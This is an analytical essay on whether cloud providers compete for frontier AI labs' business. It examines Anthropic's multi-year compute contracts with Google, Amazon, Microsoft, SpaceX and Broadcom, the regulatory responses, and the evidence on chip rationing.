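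Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google's stake in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Google had not gained material influence over the lab. A separate British inquiry into cloud computing concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well, and recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. It made no such recommendation for Google, which had a much smaller share of the British market.

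Google's AI investments came up again in the American case over its search monopoly. The Justice Department first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies that September, Google kept its stake in Anthropic. The case was about search, so selling Google Cloud was never at issue.

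The EU has also concentrated on the two larger clouds. Its Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission designate the most powerful platforms as gatekeepers and impose extra duties on them. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and whether the act was suited to cloud computing. Google Cloud was not a target. Von Thun and Colville want the Commission to speed up the two designations and open a separate investigation into Google Cloud.

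These choices make sense if the authorities were concerned about ordinary business customers, since Google is third by revenue. Authorities trying to protect frontier labs would have had more reason to start with Google, which owns the most AI chips and trains models that compete with its customers' models. As of late 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all still own their clouds.

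## Anthropic's suppliers and the argument that clouds compete

Governments have less reason to break up the big clouds if those clouds compete hard for the labs' business. A cloud can hurt a rival lab by withholding chips only if the lab cannot get them elsewhere. When several clouds want a lab's business, a cloud that turns the lab away loses the revenue, and the lab trains its models elsewhere. A large lab can prepare for a refusal by splitting its work among suppliers. High prices should also draw in new suppliers, including specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave and companies such as SpaceX that first built data centres for themselves.

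Anthropic itself makes part of the argument that clouds compete. When it announced a large TPU order in October 2025, it said that using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia let it keep improving its models while working with the whole industry. In the same announcement, Kurian of Google Cloud attributed the order to the TPU's price and efficiency, the kind of reasons a supplier gives when its customers have a choice. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 after the lab began renting computing capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic and Google both benefit if people believe the market is competitive, so their contracts are better evidence than their announcements.

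Anthropic is a useful test of the argument that clouds compete because Google sells it compute, owns part of it and competes with it. Hardly any other customer can spend as much, so if the argument fails for Anthropic, it probably fails for every independent lab. Even if it holds for Anthropic, it may not hold for a start-up with less to spend.

### Anthropic's deals with Google

The October 2025 order was for up to one million TPUs. Anthropic valued it at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic still called Amazon its main cloud provider and training partner.

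In March 2026 Google agreed to invest in Anthropic again, buying about $10 billion of non-voting shares and offering up to $20 billion more, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic can request the second sum until December 2030 if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute contracts with other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, instead put the conditional part at $30 billion.

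In April, Anthropic (2026) announced its next chip deal, with Google and Broadcom, for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. The investment site inter.capital puts the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts, nearly twice that of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

Press reports also described a commitment by Anthropic to spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years, or $40 billion a year. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, gives a minimum of about $114.5 billion over just over seven years, or roughly $16 billion a year. Zinner could not tell whether the two figures cover the same agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay Google and other providers $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which might explain part of the gap.

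### How Google's lease guarantees work

Google also promises to pay other companies' rent. By July 2026 it had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, describes this as a way for Google to sell TPUs against Nvidia's chips. A guarantee of this kind works as follows:

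1. A developer plans a data centre and finds a tenant, perhaps a young cloud company that will run AI chips there.
2. The developer needs a loan, which it will repay out of the rent. If the tenant might go bankrupt, lenders will charge more or refuse.
3. Google promises to pay the rent if the tenant stops paying.
4. The lender can now rely on Google's credit, so the developer gets its loan and builds.
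5. If the tenant always pays, the guarantee costs Google nothing. If the tenant defaults, Google pays, up to the agreed limit.

Google's guarantee is to the landlord, but it also protects the landlord's lender. The tenant still owes the rent, and a guarantor that pays can usually try to recover the money from the tenant. A lab that uses the building has no obligations under the guarantee, though it may have agreed in a separate contract to use TPUs. The $44 billion is the most Google might have to pay across all these leases, and it is separate from Google's investment in Anthropic.

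The guarantees have mixed effects on competition. They help new data centres open and put pressure on Nvidia, but a lab that wants to depend less on Google gains little from a data centre that exists because of Google's credit and runs on Google's chips. The guarantees also give Google a reason to keep its customers financially healthy. If a large lab failed and the tenants of the data centres it used stopped paying rent, Google could lose the lab's business and owe the rent.

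### The other suppliers

Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts differ most in how easily Anthropic can leave them. The figures below come from Zinner and from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), which uses an amended prospectus that raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
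| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | The same, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon for any shortfall between what it committed to spend and what it uses. If it had used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe Google about $21 billion, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic can move its work away from Google at any time, but it would still have to pay Google what it committed to spend.

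The SpaceX contracts are much looser, and SpaceX, which owns the competing lab xAI, can also end them with three months' notice. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, they will cost about $3.1 billion a month. That is almost as much as the roughly $3.3 billion a month Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, when the total was $9.86 billion. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, but it made that estimate when Anthropic was paying SpaceX only $1.25 billion a month.

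Anthropic also buys from smaller companies. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists CoreWeave and Akamai, which has a seven-year contract worth about $11.6 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) adds the specialist AI clouds Nscale and Lambda.

Anthropic's most ambitious attempt to rely less on its competitors is a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its compute investment, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But many of the chips it leases will still be Google's TPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts about $161 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom.

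Broadcom will also finance some of the rent by accepting up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, and Anthropic can use them only for this rent. This financing makes TPUs easier to choose than chips Anthropic would have to pay for immediately. Anthropic Direct could let Anthropic stop renting from Google but leave it just as dependent on Google's chip designs.

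### Why the totals disagree

Commentators' estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $542 billion to $800 billion. The October prospectus (Form S-1) left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so commentators had to add up the contracts themselves, and they included different items.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of compute deals, plus the estimate for TPU capacity from 2028 |
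| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Parekh | Commitments to named partners, including the Broadcom leases |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, 2 November | Purchase and lease obligations |
| $900.9 billion | Amended prospectus, 10 November | The same, updated |

The chip leases seem to explain most of the difference between $567 billion and $800 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) also arrived at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's own total is higher, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports, and it excludes agreements without a fixed price. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts those at another $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total above $1 trillion.

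Anthropic may never pay all of the $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing or a building, or falls under contracts that one of the parties can end. The firmest part is the $276.2 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Google's minimum is about 13% of the latest total, and Amazon's is 12%. Adding the Broadcom leases, which pay for chips that Google designed, brings Google's share to about 31%. By these figures, no single cloud dominates Anthropic's supply, but Anthropic depends much more on Google's chips than on Google Cloud.

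### Do the suppliers need Anthropic?

A lab can use competition between suppliers to bargain only if losing its business would hurt them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks signed contracts for AI compute and attributes $730.4 billion of them to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. On these shares, the HHI for buyers is about 4,000, higher than any figure for the suppliers in the first section. The ledger counts contracts at their maximum value and omits the chips that Google or Meta use themselves, so it exaggerates the labs' share of the whole market. Still, a cloud that wants a very large outside customer for AI chips has few to choose from.

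Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, signed a contract with Anthropic in November 2025. Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic in the spring of 2026, weeks apart, and all three clouds sell Claude to their own customers. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic scrambling for capacity because it had not expected so much demand. The speed and scale of the deals are good evidence that it had a choice of suppliers.

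In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents. Anthropic does not name the seller, but SpaceX earned about $5.0 billion in the same quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

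Other rivals also buy compute from each other. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to rent capacity from Google Cloud, and later that month OpenAI said it was testing TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale. Google has reportedly bought compute from SpaceX. These deals make it harder to argue that companies with competing models will refuse to sell to each other. But they may only reflect a shortage, since Google would hardly need a competitor's chips if it had enough of its own.

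Some suppliers depend on Anthropic much more than others. Cape Fear Advisors compared a year's spending under each contract with the supplier's annual revenue. Anthropic's spending equaled about 4% of revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, 2% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon, but 39% at Akamai and 63% at SpaceX. At Nscale, it was about 23 times the company's revenue. A threat to leave would worry the smaller suppliers, but losing the contract would barely reduce Google's sales.

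Nolan put Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14%, worth about $135 billion at the valuation of June 2026, or about eight years of the minimum payments. Google would damage its own investment if it deprived Anthropic of chips.

### What critics can answer

Anthropic has fewer real alternatives than suppliers. By Kahn's count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which develop AI models, account for at least $389.9 billion of the $475 billion in cloud purchases, or about 82%. Anthropic can move work from one competitor to another, but it cannot yet get most of its compute from companies that have no models of their own.

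Several of the specialist AI clouds, the obvious alternative to the large providers, are fragile. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money for its contract, and $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. Anthropic warns in the amended prospectus that if outside financing becomes unavailable, suppliers may deliver capacity late, raise the price or fail to deliver at all. New suppliers do enter when prices are high, as people who argue that clouds compete would expect, but some can borrow only because a customer like Anthropic has already signed a contract.

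Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, which complicates the bargaining. The contracts limit Google's stake to 14.99% and Amazon's to 12%, although each company can waive its own limit. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which fits the British regulator's finding that Google lacked material influence. Investors can still influence a lab through funding. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones in their commercial agreements, so moving work to a rival cloud could delay the next payment. Anthropic redacted the milestones, chip prices and Google's revenue targets from the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this influence is.

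Google's stake in Anthropic also does not protect labs that lack such an investor. The $135 billion stake gives Google a reason to treat Anthropic well, but Google has no such reason to help a new lab that competes with both Anthropic and DeepMind. AI Now raised a similar concern in 2023.

Long contracts also limit competition among Anthropic's suppliers, who compete before it signs and much less for the following seven to ten years. Anthropic has a reason to accept long contracts, because it must order capacity years before it knows how much it will sell. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that ordering too little sends customers to competitors and ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay. But AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts, about two-thirds of those it tracks, as non-cancellable. The clouds now compete mainly for Anthropic's growth, which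 has been large so far but would shrink if demand slowed.

A small lab could not copy most of this. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice its commitments for the next year. It also spent years writing software that assigns work to different chips on different clouds. A start-up that can neither promise a decade of payments nor rewrite its software for three kinds of chip will probably buy from a single cloud, at the short-term price that cut into Anthropic's margins.

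### Evidence of refusal and rationing

The start-up in the FTC staff study is still the best-documented case of a cloud provider putting a lab at a disadvantage. Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus describe nothing comparable. Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from how it uses their services. Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from later lawsuits, so the warnings show that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but not that a supplier has done either of these things.

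Two delays that could look like rationing had other causes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft. No supplier caused that delay. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. A late delivery can hurt a lab as much as a refusal, but in this case Microsoft was short of capacity itself.

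Clouds can also ration chips without refusing anyone, by filling one customer's order before another's. A lab whose chips are late may never learn why, and if it does, its contract might forbid it to complain in public. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that clouds treat labs fairly. In the FTC's case, the large partner got the chips, so a lab of Anthropic's size has less to fear from this kind of rationing than a start-up does, and may even gain from it.
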